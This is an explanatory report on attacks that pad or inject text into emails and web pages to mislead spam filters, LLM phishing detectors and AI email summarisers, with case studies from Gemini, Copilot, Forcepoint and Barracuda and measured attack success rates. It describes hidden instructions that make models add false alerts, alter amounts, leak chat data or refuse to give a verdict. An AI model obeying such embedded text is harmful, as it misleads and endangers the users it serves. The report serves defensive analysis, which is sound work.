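Attackers padded their emails long before language models were used to screen them. A statistical spam filter learns from past mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. Words more common in spam raise an email's score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it, so spammers started adding words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek (2005) call this a good word attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* and measure how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter.

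The researchers trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. A naive Bayes filter works out the weight of each word separately, while a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) learns all the weights together. Both add up the weights of the words in an email and compare the total with a threshold. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

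| How the attacker chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the email look more like spam | Makes the email look more like spam |
| Common words from news, speech and other English text | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more common in such text than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Words found with 3,000 to 4,300 test emails | 59 | 20 |
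| Words found with 62,000 to 69,000 test emails | 29 | 9 |

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) stressed that random and common words had failed against the naive Bayes filter. Random words backfired because a lot of spam already contained them. But an attacker who chose words by comparing ordinary English with spam did far better, without sending the filter any test messages.

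The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but an attacker who could send test emails could defeat it more easily. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it resists padding.

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. However, the new test used the same word lists, so it doesn't show how well the filters would work against new ones. Lowd and Meek also considered looking for lists of unrelated words, but pointed out that an attacker could instead use ordinary paragraphs rich in the right words.

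### An invented example with weights

Suppose a logistic model scores the Harbour Tools invoice with these invented weights:

| Part of the email | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline for any email | -2 |
| Link that opens a different domain | +2 |
| HTML attachment | +2 |
| Lookalike domain | +1.5 |
| Urgent language | +0.5 |
| Total | 4 |
| Added harmless words | -4 |
| New total | 0 |

The model converts a total *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(-s)), which gives 0.98 for a total of 4 and 0.50 for a total of 0. If the filter quarantines everything at 0.8 or above, it stops the original invoice and delivers the padded one. The attacker could use less padding, because harmless words totaling -2.7 would bring the probability just below 0.8.

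The link, attachment and domain still contribute a total of 5.5 points, but because the model adds all the points together, harmless words can cancel out unrelated evidence.

Recent detectors that add up weights have the same weakness. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested one that looks for prompt injection rather than phishing. Padding attacks with random harmless emails did not reduce the share it caught, and padding them with the emails it rated least risky had only a modest effect. Adding ordinary words with strongly negative weights did cause it to miss attacks. An attacker has to know something about the weights to choose those words. Vendors would not normally publish the weights, but Lowd and Meek's test emails are one way to learn about them.

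### An invented example with averages

A system could instead split an email into passages, score each one and take the average. In this second invented example, the invoice has four passages that score 0.9 each, so the average is 0.9. The attacker adds sixteen newsletter passages that score 0.05 each. The average falls to (4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.22, although the original passages still score 0.9. Even a single newsletter passage would lower the average to 0.73, which is below a threshold of 0.8.

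A system that uses the highest score instead of the average still gets 0.9, however much harmless text the attacker adds. But long legitimate emails have more passages that could score high by mistake. If each harmless passage had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a legitimate email with twenty passages would have an 18% chance of causing a false alarm.

### What changes when a language model reads the text

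Neither example literally describes how an LLM reaches a verdict. In an LLM, a word's effect depends on the text around it, so no word has a fixed weight. The model also normally generates a label from the whole input instead of scoring passages separately and averaging them, so one link might decide the verdict despite twenty harmless paragraphs. Padding may also make a malicious verdict more likely, since a paragraph about running shoes that would be normal in a newsletter is strange in an invoice.

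Liu and Stirewalt, in *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, padded phishing emails with harmless words and tested them on DistilBERT, a small language model that can serve as a classifier. It detected 99.7% of the original emails, 99.0% when the words came at the end and 95.9% when they came at the beginning. Out of 1,000 phishing emails, the model would miss 3 without the added words and 41 with them at the beginning. Rewriting the emails in a polished, professional style reduced detection further, to 88.0%. The paper is a poster that doesn't report how many words the attacks added, and DistilBERT is far smaller than current general-purpose LLMs, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to them.

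Very long inputs may be a bigger problem for large models. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven LLMs on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. The models detected nearly all of those under 500 KB, but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, in which large amounts of legitimate library code surrounded the malicious part. Cloudflare says some scripts exceeded the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once), and in others that did fit, the harmless code diluted the model's attention.

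This evidence is only suggestive for email. Cloudflare compared different scripts, so the large ones may have been harder to judge for reasons other than size, and it had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' limits. Three megabytes of text would also be extremely long for an email.

Cloudflare also added comments with false safety claims to the scripts. Average detection was lowest, at 53%, when these comments made up less than 1% of a file. Part of this result may reflect file size, because the same number of comments is a smaller share of a larger file, and the models missed more of the large files anyway. At 1,000 comments, some models became more likely to flag the files again, apparently because of the repetition, a clue that newsletter text would not provide.

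### Newsletters and fiction in phishing emails

The emails that Bertiger and Wescott described in May 2026 contained this kind of padding. One was a fake cloud storage renewal notice with hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter. Bertiger and Wescott think the attacker chose a newsletter that spam filters had accepted before, in the hope that an AI system would accept the phishing email too.

The other email used health insurance as its pretext and contained a passage of fiction in almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott traced the passage to a romance novel. They think the attacker wanted the email to resemble the stories that writers send to subscribers through services such as Substack. The passage is about colleagues reviewing a guide, so it also somewhat resembles office correspondence.

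Sublime's product caught both emails. In the storage notice, it detected brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. The newsletter text did not remove these signals. Bertiger and Wescott believe padding could change a verdict if there is enough of it and the other signals are weak. Wescott told IT Brew that they had not seen it work.

The logistic example shows why weak signals matter. Without the HTML attachment, the invoice would total 2 instead of 4. Harmless words worth -0.7 would then be enough to get it delivered, while the full invoice would need words worth -2.7.

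Attackers were already padding phishing emails in this way by October 2024, when Dyer (2024) presented a sample of 40 in *Creating noise* for the email security company Egress. Dyer (2026), in *Creating Noise*, describes the same emails as having harmless material at the bottom, usually after more than 100 blank lines. About 63% of the padding was bulk mail such as advertisements, 31% came from legitimate email threads and 6% was random text.

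The padding often included links to well-known sites. Emails with links had an average of 4.7 harmless links and 1.9 malicious ones. A system that averaged the reputation of all the links would therefore have the same weakness as one that averages passages. The sample can't show how often padding succeeds, because the vendor's product had identified all 40 emails.

### Whether padding is prompt injection

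Bertiger and Wescott call the newsletter and fiction text indirect prompt injection because their definition covers any extra text that confuses an AI model into doing something unintended. Koide and colleagues, like Microsoft, use a narrower definition that requires the text to contain instructions, which the Adidas newsletter doesn't. Sublime's own analysis agent described the fiction as "content displacement" meant to evade spam filters. Microsoft likewise classed splitting words with invisible characters as filter evasion.

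The choice of name affects the statistics. Scholten and Filar write that attacks like those in the May post account for almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees, but many of these would not count under the narrower definition. "Padding" is a clearer name for harmless text that contains no instruction and no claim about the email.

### Text that disrupts the analysis

An automated system can act on an LLM's response only if the response arrives in time and in a format the software can read. Added text can interfere with this in several ways:

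| Disruption | What the added text does | What the system may get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Includes material that the model or a content filter rejects | A refusal or an error message |
| Malformed output | Asks for a different format, language or set of field names | A response that the software can't read |
| Excessive reasoning | Gives the model a long or endless task | A late or incomplete response |
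| Truncated input | Uses up the space available for the email | A verdict on only part of the email |

Developers train LLMs to decline certain requests, and a model may also refuse when its task is only to analyse forbidden material. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, found text that exploits this in Shai-Hulud, malware that targets software packages. If the text makes an AI scanner refuse, the scanner never reaches the malicious code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) explains that this can work on systems that feed the beginning of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted data. Conventional tools that search the code or monitor its behaviour still work. The same weakness could affect a triage agent that reads Invoice_4471.pdf.html from the top.

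Malformed output can hide a correct analysis. In some of Koide and colleagues' tests on phishing websites, the model's explanation still mentioned signs of phishing, but the structured part of the response was unusable. The software therefore had no verdict, although an analyst who read the explanation would have had a useful warning.

Injected text can also disrupt an otherwise independent check that needs information from the model. Some systems ask a model which brand a page imitates, and can then compare the page's domain with the brand's real ones. Koide and colleagues found that injected text could lead the model to name a fictitious organisation instead. If this happened with the Harbour Tools invoice, the software might compare harbourtools-billing.example with the wrong company's domain, or skip the comparison.

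Researchers count these failures differently. Koide and colleagues treat every missing or invalid verdict as a successful attack, because either one breaks an automated system. Cloudflare found that some of the most capable models returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained 1,000 or more comments. However, it excluded malformed responses when calculating how detection varied with the share of comments. The first method better reflects the risk to a defender whose system acts without human review.

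When a system truncates emails, the order of the text in the raw message matters. Suppose the system gives the model only the first 8,000 characters of each email, and the attacker puts 10,000 characters of hidden newsletter text before the invoice. The clerk sees the invoice, but the model analyzes only newsletter text. Padding at the end, as in Dyer's sample, would have no effect because the software would cut it off. Truncation is harder to notice than a refusal because the model still returns a normal verdict, so the system should record how much of each message the model received.

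### The Gmail-themed email of August 2025

In August 2025, an analyst named Anurag reported a phishing email that may have been meant to make an AI security tool reason excessively. Cybersecurity News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* describes the email as a fake notice that the recipient's password was about to expire. The link in the email went through a Microsoft address to a page with a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated scanners, and then to a Gmail-themed login page.

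*Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes an email whose plain-text version contained injected instructions for an AI system to reason in many layers and generate many separate perspectives. A model that complied might take much longer to answer, or reach its output limit before giving a verdict. A classifier that read only the HTML version would not have received the injected text.

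Anurag, whom Apostol quotes, thought the wording strongly suggested prompt injection, but he could not rule out that it was a false flag or noise meant to obscure the message. Cybersecurity News leaves out this caveat and presents the text as designed to hijack AI security tools. Neither account names a tool that the text delayed or misled.

Cybersecurity News reports that the email did reach the inbox, perhaps because it came through SendGrid, a legitimate bulk email service. It also attributes the delivery to the email failing DMARC, a check on whether the authenticated domain matches the visible sender's. That can't be right as stated, because a DMARC failure counts against a message.

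### When the model returns no verdict

The harm from a disrupted analysis depends on what the system does next. Suppose a filter quarantines an email if the model's response is "phishing" and delivers everything else. If text in the Harbour Tools invoice causes the model to refuse, the response is not "phishing", so the filter delivers the invoice. The attacker doesn't need a "safe" verdict.

The same mistake is possible with numbers. If the software replaces a missing risk score with 0, the invoice gets the lowest possible score because the analysis failed. A similar default in a triage tool could close the clerk's report before anyone has assessed it.

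Dyer claims that some email security tools release a message if the scan takes too long, but he doesn't name any. A time limit is reasonable because people expect their mail promptly, but releasing the message gives attackers a reason to slow the scan down.

Emails that are slow to analyze can also delay other messages. A triage tool that handles one report at a time and takes 5 seconds for each can process 720 an hour. If injected text makes 50 reports take a minute each, they occupy the tool for 50 minutes while genuine warnings wait in the queue.

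Blocking every email that has no verdict would stop legitimate mail whenever the model had a fault, so a missing verdict needs its own outcome, such as a retry or review by an analyst. A defender can check the current behaviour by simulating a refusal, an unreadable response and a timeout in turn with a harmless test email, and seeing where the email ends up each time.

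## How an email summary can become falsely reassuring

Software can detect when a verdict is missing, but a summary that omits the one fact its reader needed looks like any other summary, because every summary leaves something out.

A verdict is one of a few labels, so a defender can compare it with what the email turned out to be. Summaries are harder to check because there is no single correct version. Two people could summarise the Harbour Tools invoice differently and both do it well, so it is hard to say when a missing detail is an error, and harder to count such errors across thousands of emails.

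A bad summary also affects the recipient more directly than a bad verdict. If a filter wrongly delivers the invoice, the clerk still sees the email and may notice the odd domain, but a clerk who reads only the summary can't notice anything it omits.

### An accurate summary of the Harbour Tools invoice

Even if the invoice contains no injected text, an assistant could write that Harbour Tools has sent invoice 4471 and asks for payment, but leave out the sender's address, the link's destination and the attachment's type.

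Ordinary shortening can explain each gap. The software may give the model only the sender's display name, and even a model that receives the full address may write "Harbour Tools" because it is shorter. Converting the email to plain text may have removed the link's destination. The model may receive only the attachment's file name, and "the invoice" is a reasonable description of a file called Invoice_4471.pdf.html.

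The summary also states as fact that Harbour Tools sent the email, when this is only the email's claim. A more careful summary would describe it as an email from harbourtools-billing.example that presents itself as a Harbour Tools invoice. A developer can ask for this wording in the prompt, but the model may not always use it, especially if the email contains text meant to prevent that.

### Omission, alteration and addition

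Injected text can change a summary in three ways:

| Change | Example for the invoice | Effect on the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission of a warning sign | Nothing about the link opening pay-review.example | No reason to check the link |
| Alteration of a fact | The attachment becomes "a PDF" | Expects a document, not a web page |
| Addition of a false statement | The company has paid this sender before | A new reason to trust the email |

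Software can check altered or added facts in a summary by comparing them with the email. An omitted fact isn't there to compare, so finding omissions requires a list of facts the summary should contain, such as the sender's domain. To tell whether injected text caused an omission, a defender also needs a summary of the same email without that text. If that summary omits the domain too, the injected text didn't cause the omission.

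### Gemini's false password warning

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) described an attack on the email summaries in Gemini for Workspace, Google's AI assistant for business users. A researcher had reported the attack to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI.

The test email looked harmless, but its HTML contained hidden instructions for Gemini to end its summary with a warning that the recipient's password had been stolen and a phone number to call. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini included the warning, which seemed to come from Google. The hidden text imitated an administrator's instruction, and Figueroa believes this led Gemini to prioritize it over the rest of the email.

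The attack needed no link or attachment, so checks on those would have found nothing suspicious. Figueroa does not give the number of attempts or successes, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

Google told SecurityWeek that it had deployed strong defences against prompt injection and had seen no evidence of attackers using this method (Kovacs, *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). Tom's Guide reports that some of the defences were not yet in place at the time. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) lists several defences, including training the models further and removing suspicious links from summaries. None of these accounts says whether Google repeated the demonstration after making its changes.

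Removing links would not have stopped this attack, because the false warning used a phone number. It could also hide evidence. If Gemini silently removed the link to pay-review.example from a summary of the Harbour Tools invoice, the clerk couldn't click it there, but also wouldn't learn that the email contained a suspicious link. The summary should include a note that a link was removed and why.

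According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google declined to fix a related attack that hides instructions in invisible characters because it considered the attack social engineering (manipulation of the user), not a security bug. Defenders therefore can't assume that a vendor will fix every reported way to manipulate a summary.

### Three places to summarise with Copilot

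*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, reports a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot. Permiso tested three places where a user can ask for an email summary: Outlook's "Summarize" button, the Copilot chat pane beside the message in Outlook, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

The results depended on the email and where the summary was requested. When a short email contained an obvious instruction, Outlook's summary button detected it and refused to summarise the message. With a longer, more realistic email, the button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the injected text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but in some mail programs it followed the hidden instructions. Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add the attacker's text.

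The added text was again a false security alert, this time about an unfamiliar sign-in, and included a link. In one test, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put information from them into the attacker's link. Clicking the link could have sent that information to the attacker. The vulnerability database dbugs classes the problem as a possible information disclosure and gives it a severity score of 7.1 on *Andi Ahmeti*, its page about the Permiso researcher who found it.

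A refusal from one version of Copilot doesn't necessarily protect the user. Permiso expects people to switch to whichever version answers, and few users would know that the versions have different defences. Defenders have to test every place where employees can request a summary, because a good result in Outlook doesn't show that Teams is safe.

Permiso reported the behaviour on January 23, 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it five days later. Microsoft began releasing fixes in February and told Permiso on March 11 that they had reached all affected versions. The next day it published the vulnerability as CVE-2026-26133. This finding is firmer than the Gemini one because Microsoft reproduced it, although Permiso doesn't give the number of trials either.

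### Forcepoint's ten pairs of summaries

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* provides the counts that the other two demonstrations lack. Gibney, who works for the security company Forcepoint, built a summariser for the test instead of attacking a commercial one, so no vendor had a product to fix.

The summariser consisted of an Outlook add-in that read the message and a short program that combined the headers and body into one prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Outlook then displayed the model's response. Gibney prepared two emails that looked almost identical to the recipient, but one contained hidden text. The hidden text included a different amount and date, presented as the correct ones, and an instruction not to mention the hidden text or the version the recipient could see.

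The model received 1,009 characters of the injected email, but the recipient saw only 537. The other 472 were the injected text. The only visible difference was some extra space before the sign-off, which Gibney says an attacker could easily avoid.

Gibney decided what to count before running the test, then had the model summarise each email ten times:

| Content of the summary | Clean email | Injected email |
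| --- | --- | --- |
| The false amount, EUR 46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time, September 3 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name of a person in the real email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline, August 21 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the ten injected summaries mentioned a contradiction, so a reader had no reason to suspect one. The model normally included the name and the deadline when it summarized the clean email, so the injected text, rather than ordinary shortening, caused it to omit them from the injected summaries.

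Gibney's ten-out-of-ten result is weak evidence about other emails or models. All ten runs used the same message and model at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes the model's output as repeatable as possible, so they are close to one result repeated ten times. The test also can't separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of the instruction, because the clean email contained neither hidden text nor the instruction.

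The summariser had no protection. Its prompt told the model only that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email, and did not warn it that the email might contain instructions. The program did not remove hidden text or separate the headers from the body. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system, but ReversingLabs, another security company, reports him as saying that the test proves the attack works reliably "in production conditions". The experiment's design doesn't support that claim. The result should concern a company that has connected a mailbox to a model with a few lines of code, but is weak evidence about a commercial assistant with several layers of defence.

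### False alarms and false reassurance

The Gemini and Copilot demonstrations produced false alarms. In both, the attacker's text added an urgent warning to a harmless-looking email, and the danger was that the reader would act on it. Forcepoint's test produced a calm summary with false facts, which is closer to false reassurance. But Gibney did not test whether injected text could make a model leave out a sign of phishing, such as a lookalike domain. The summary did leave out a name and a deadline, which makes such an omission plausible for an unprotected summariser but does not show it directly.

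Figueroa suggests filtering Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This could have caught the false password warning and the Copilot alert. But a reassuring summary of the Harbour Tools invoice might contain none of these things, so the filter would let it through.

A vendor's fix for false alerts may not prevent omissions. For example, blocking links in a summary doesn't restore a sender's address that the summary left out.

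### Barracuda's password-protected attachment

On October 7, 2026, the security company Barracuda described hidden text for AI assistants that it had found in a real phishing campaign. Mascellino reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence. Its "From" and "To" fields contained the same mailbox, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

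The email had a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the body. Password protection can keep conventional security tools from scanning a file that the recipient can still open. Barracuda says opening this attachment would have led to stolen credentials or malware.

The hidden text gave the attacker a second way to reach the same person. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) gives the example of a user who ignores the suspicious email and later asks an assistant to summarise the inbox. If the hidden text works, the summary describes the email as legitimate or urgent. Calling it legitimate would falsely reassure the user, while calling it urgent would be closer to the false alarms in the earlier demonstrations. An attacker could try to make the summary do both.

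Barracuda also described an invoice email containing hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. For the Harbour Tools invoice, this could put a new bank account on the clerk's task list. The clerk might then mistake a request from an unknown sender for a task the assistant had identified.

Both accounts describe what the hidden text could do to an assistant, but neither reports a case in which it changed a summary. Arntz points out that the text may not even reach the model. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the GenAI Security Project at OWASP, a software security organisation, told ReversingLabs that he had seen signs of attackers experimenting with indirect prompt injection but no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email. The campaign fits that description, since it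 shows an attempt but not how common such attempts are.

### Whether readers trust a summary more than an email

The danger of a false summary depends partly on how much people trust it. In *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026), Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti says people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". Apollo Raines, a software developer quoted by Arntz, makes the same argument. The argument is plausible, especially when a summary appears in a panel that looks like part of the company's own software, but both statements are opinions unsupported by measurements.

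The email security company IRONSCALES surveyed 501 IT and cybersecurity professionals in the United States about incidents involving AI tools. Among organisations that had experienced one, 42% reported that a tool had summarised or acted on a malicious email. This figure combines two very different events and doesn't show whether injected text misled the tools. An accurate summary of a phishing email would seem to count, even if the email contained no injected text and the reader ignored it.

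A direct test would give some people the Harbour Tools invoice and others only a summary of it, then compare how many in each group would pay. The summary would need two versions, one with the sender's full address and one without. Even a very suspicious clerk can't recognise a lookalike domain without seeing the address, so if every summary left it out, it would be unclear whether people paid because they trusted the assistant or because they lacked information.

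### Facts to display with every summary

Missing information can mislead even a sceptical reader, so the mail program should display certain facts beside every summary. It should take them from the message's data and the receiving server's checks, not from the language model.

| Fact | What to display for the invoice | What would mislead the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full sender address | The whole address, ending in harbourtools-billing.example | Only the name "Harbour Tools" |
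| Link destination | pay-review.example | The link text, harbourtools.example |
| Attachment type | An HTML file that opens in a browser | Only the file name |
| Authentication result | Passed for harbourtools-billing.example | "Verified sender" |

The summary should name the domain that passed authentication, so the clerk can compare it with the supplier's address. A green tick or the word "verified" would only make the summary more reassuring, since the fake invoice passes. The software should use the result from the company's own mail server, because a sender can write a false result into the headers.

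The attachment type should come from the file's contents, because the attacker chooses the file name. In a case like Barracuda's, the display should also show that the file is password-protected and that the software could not scan it. Those details would have been more useful than the sender's address, which belonged to a public-sector domain and might have looked trustworthy.

When an email has many links, the software should list their registrable domains instead of every full address. A newsletter might contain 40 links that lead to only three domains, which are easier for the reader to check. The software should not list only the most familiar domains, because attackers already surround malicious links with harmless ones.

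These facts belong in a fixed place outside the generated text. If they appeared within the summary, injected text could make the model add false ones in the same style. Figueroa similarly recommends visually separating AI-generated text from source material. The program can also display the summary as plain text, without clickable links or special formatting, so that an added alert looks less like a system message.

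Inbox digests are harder because an assistant that condenses 30 emails into one paragraph has no obvious place for 30 sets of facts. A request from the Harbour Tools invoice could appear next to one from a colleague. Each task in the digest should at least include the sender's full address and a link to the original message. The digest should omit any task whose source can't be identified.

The four facts would not have exposed the false amount in Forcepoint's test, because the attack changed the message's content, not its sender, links or attachments. Gibney recommends comparing a model's output with the source. For amounts, dates and phone numbers, ordinary software can do this by searching the email's visible text for each one. In Forcepoint's test, it would not have found EUR 46,200 there and could have told the reader to open the email before relying on the summary. The software has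 to allow for different formats, such as "EUR 46,200" and "46.200 €", and it can't detect a false amount that the attacker has also put in the visible text.

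## How often the attacks succeed

The demonstrations with summaries used only a few emails, so they can't give a general success rate. Two larger experiments measured how often injected text changes a verdict. Both report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve what the study counts as success. Koide and colleagues measured rates of 10% to 85% in their main test on phishing web pages, and Hasan and colleagues measured 1% to 12% on phishing emails.

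### Two thousand phishing pages

Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for ten brands that phishers often impersonate, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They wrote 25 messages to inject and chose eight places to put them, such as the title, a comment or faint text at the top, then made a separate version of each login page for every combination of message and place, 2,000 pages in all. A model received each page's HTML, screenshot and address and had to decide whether the page was phishing.

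When the ten pages were tested without injected text, five times for each combination of model and prompt, the models identified every page as phishing. The injected text therefore very probably caused the failures on the 2,000 pages.

The test favoured the defender in two ways. The models can probably recognise the real domains of famous brands, and the fake pages had addresses made of random letters, which look suspicious on their own. A page imitating a small supplier such as Harbour Tools from a lookalike domain would probably be easier to pass off as safe.

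The simple prompt contained only the question of whether the page was phishing. The detailed prompt also included instructions for inspecting the domain, appearance and HTML.

| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% |

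With the detailed prompt, GPT-5 failed on about 200 pages instead of about 800. The prompt helped Llama and Gemma much less and made Grok worse, so a prompt that protects one model may not protect another. All four models did best with InjectDefuser, the researchers' own defence.

### False verdicts and missing verdicts

These rates include more than false "safe" verdicts, because Koide and colleagues also counted missing and invalid verdicts as successes for the attacker.

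The effect of this definition is clearest in a separate test, in which they left the pages unchanged and put injected text only in the web address. They put each of five messages in four parts of the address for each of the ten brands, for 200 samples in total. With the simple prompt, the attack success rate was 20.0% for GPT-5, 33.5% for Grok, 22.0% for Llama and 0% for Gemma. The detailed prompt reduced the rate to 1.0% for GPT-5 and 2.0% for Grok, but only to 16.0% for Llama.

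With the simple prompt, all 40 of GPT-5's failures were refusals to answer, triggered by the same well-known override command. GPT-5 never labeled a page safe, so its attack success rate would have been 0% if only false "safe" verdicts had counted. Llama rarely refused, but it was misled by false explanations, such as a claim that the page was for security education.

GPT-5 and Llama have similar rates but pose different risks. A system that holds every message without a verdict for review would stop all 40 pages that GPT-5 refused to judge. It would let through most of the pages that Llama misjudged, because Llama returned a normal verdict for them.

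In the main test, the five types of message also had different aims. These are the results for GPT-5 with the simple prompt:

| Type of injected text | Pages | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False context, such as a training exercise | 400 | 58.3% |
| A new persona or weaker standard of judgement | 640 | 35.6% |
| Material meant to cause a refusal | 320 | 15.9% |
| A different output format | 400 | About 46% |
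| A long or distracting task | 240 | 42.8% |

The figure for output format was calculated from the other rates and the overall total. The first two types are mainly meant to produce a false verdict, and they account for about 460 of the roughly 800 successes. Counting only those, GPT-5 failed on about 23% of the 2,000 pages. This is a rough estimate because a new persona can also lead to a malformed answer.

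False context worked even better on some of the other models. It succeeded in 97.3% of attempts against Grok with the simple prompt and 99.8% with the detailed one, and in 94.3% of attempts against Llama with the detailed prompt. The detailed prompt gave these models more to inspect, but the false context still misled them in most attempts.

An overall rate is an average over the messages the researchers wrote, so it depends on their mix. If they had written eight false contexts and five personas instead of the reverse, GPT-5's rate would probably have been higher. A real attacker can choose the message that works best and send only that one. Finding that message is fairly easy when the target is Llama or Gemma, because anyone can download these models and test messages on them privately.

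### Where the text was on the page

Text in metadata, comments, scripts and invisible elements was generally more effective than text that appeared on the page. With the simple prompt, faint text at the top of the page succeeded in 5.2% of attempts against GPT-5 (13 of 250), 40.4% against Grok and 63.2% against Llama. Text in comments and scripts succeeded against Llama in 98.6% of attempts with the simple prompt and 94.4% with the detailed prompt.

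GPT-5's low rate for faint text is encouraging for defenders who want to use screenshots. A smaller test by Koide and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because it imitated parts of existing screenshot-based systems. They put faint text on 40 pages and gave the models one of two narrow tasks. When the task was to decide whether a page asks for login details, the attack success rate was 25.0% for Llama, 20.0% for GPT-5, 7.5% for Grok and 2.5% for Gemma. When the task was to name the brand, the rate was 12.5% for GPT-5, 5.0% for Grok and 2.5% for both Llama and Gemma.

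A 2.5% rate on 40 pages is a single failure, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The test still shows that using a screenshot and a narrow question doesn't remove the problem.

Brand mattered much less than the type or placement of the injected text. The most and least affected brands usually differed by 11 to 17 percentage points.

### Twenty-five real pages

The imitation pages were simpler than real ones, so Koide and colleagues repeated the test on 25 phishing pages recently found online. They chose pages that every model had identified correctly with every prompt. They added three types of injected text in three places, which produced 225 variants.

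| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% |

GPT-5's rates are higher here than in the main test. This doesn't mean that real pages are more vulnerable, because the smaller test also used fewer hiding places and left out the messages meant to cause a refusal, which had been the least effective against GPT-5. The 225 variants also come from only 25 pages, so they provide less evidence than 225 separate pages would.

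The detailed prompt improved Grok's results on the real pages but worsened them on the imitation ones. A defender who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the prompt.

### A thousand phishing emails

Hasan and colleagues tested actual emails, so their study is more relevant to a mail filter. They added a single instruction to 1,000 phishing emails, telling the model to label emails safe. GPT-4o then missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% and Grok-3 missed 12.3%.

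The paper's attack success rates may include emails that the models would have missed anyway, because Hasan and colleagues did not subtract them. The models had misclassified 5%, 6% and 12% of the 2,000 emails from which these 1,000 were drawn. Those error rates combine missed phishing with false alarms, so they don't show how many of the 1,000 each model missed before the instruction was added. The instruction could have caused all 123 of Grok-3's misses, or only 23 if the model had already missed 100.

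The second test is easier to interpret because it has a baseline. Hasan and colleagues started with phishing emails that all three models had detected, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in professional business language. This left 189 usable emails. They tested each email without injected text, then with each of six types of injected text, which made 1,134 injected cases.

| Model | Missed without injected text | Expected misses in 1,134 cases if the text had no effect | Actual misses with injected text |
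| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 189 (4.2%) | 48 | 13 (1.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 189 (12.7%) | 144 | 33 (2.9%) |
| Grok-3 | 0 of 189 | 0 | 18 (1.6%) |

GPT-4o and Claude missed far fewer emails with the injected text than without it. Only Grok-3 became less accurate. On these figures, an attacker who wanted to get past GPT-4o or Claude would have done better to rewrite the email without adding the injected text.

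The most likely explanation is that the injected text looked suspicious. All six types, even the one that supplies a false context, state which label the model should give, which an honest business email would not do. Hasan and colleagues don't specify which of their three prompts they used in each of the two tests, so a difference in prompts could also have contributed.

The paper also reports perfect precision, meaning that every phishing verdict was correct, but the injection tests contained no legitimate emails, so a phishing verdict could not have been wrong. Its conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40% for rewriting, injection and translation together, but no injection result is above 12.3%. The upper end may come from false alarms on translated emails, which are a different kind of error.

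### Why the two studies differ

| | Koide and colleagues | Hasan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | HTML, screenshot and address of a web page | Text of an email |
| Injected text | 25 messages of five types, many without a direct command to call the page safe | Six messages that all give the wanted label |
| Models | GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 |
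| Success | Any response other than a phishing verdict | A "safe" verdict |
| Unreadable answers | Counted as successes | Excluded |

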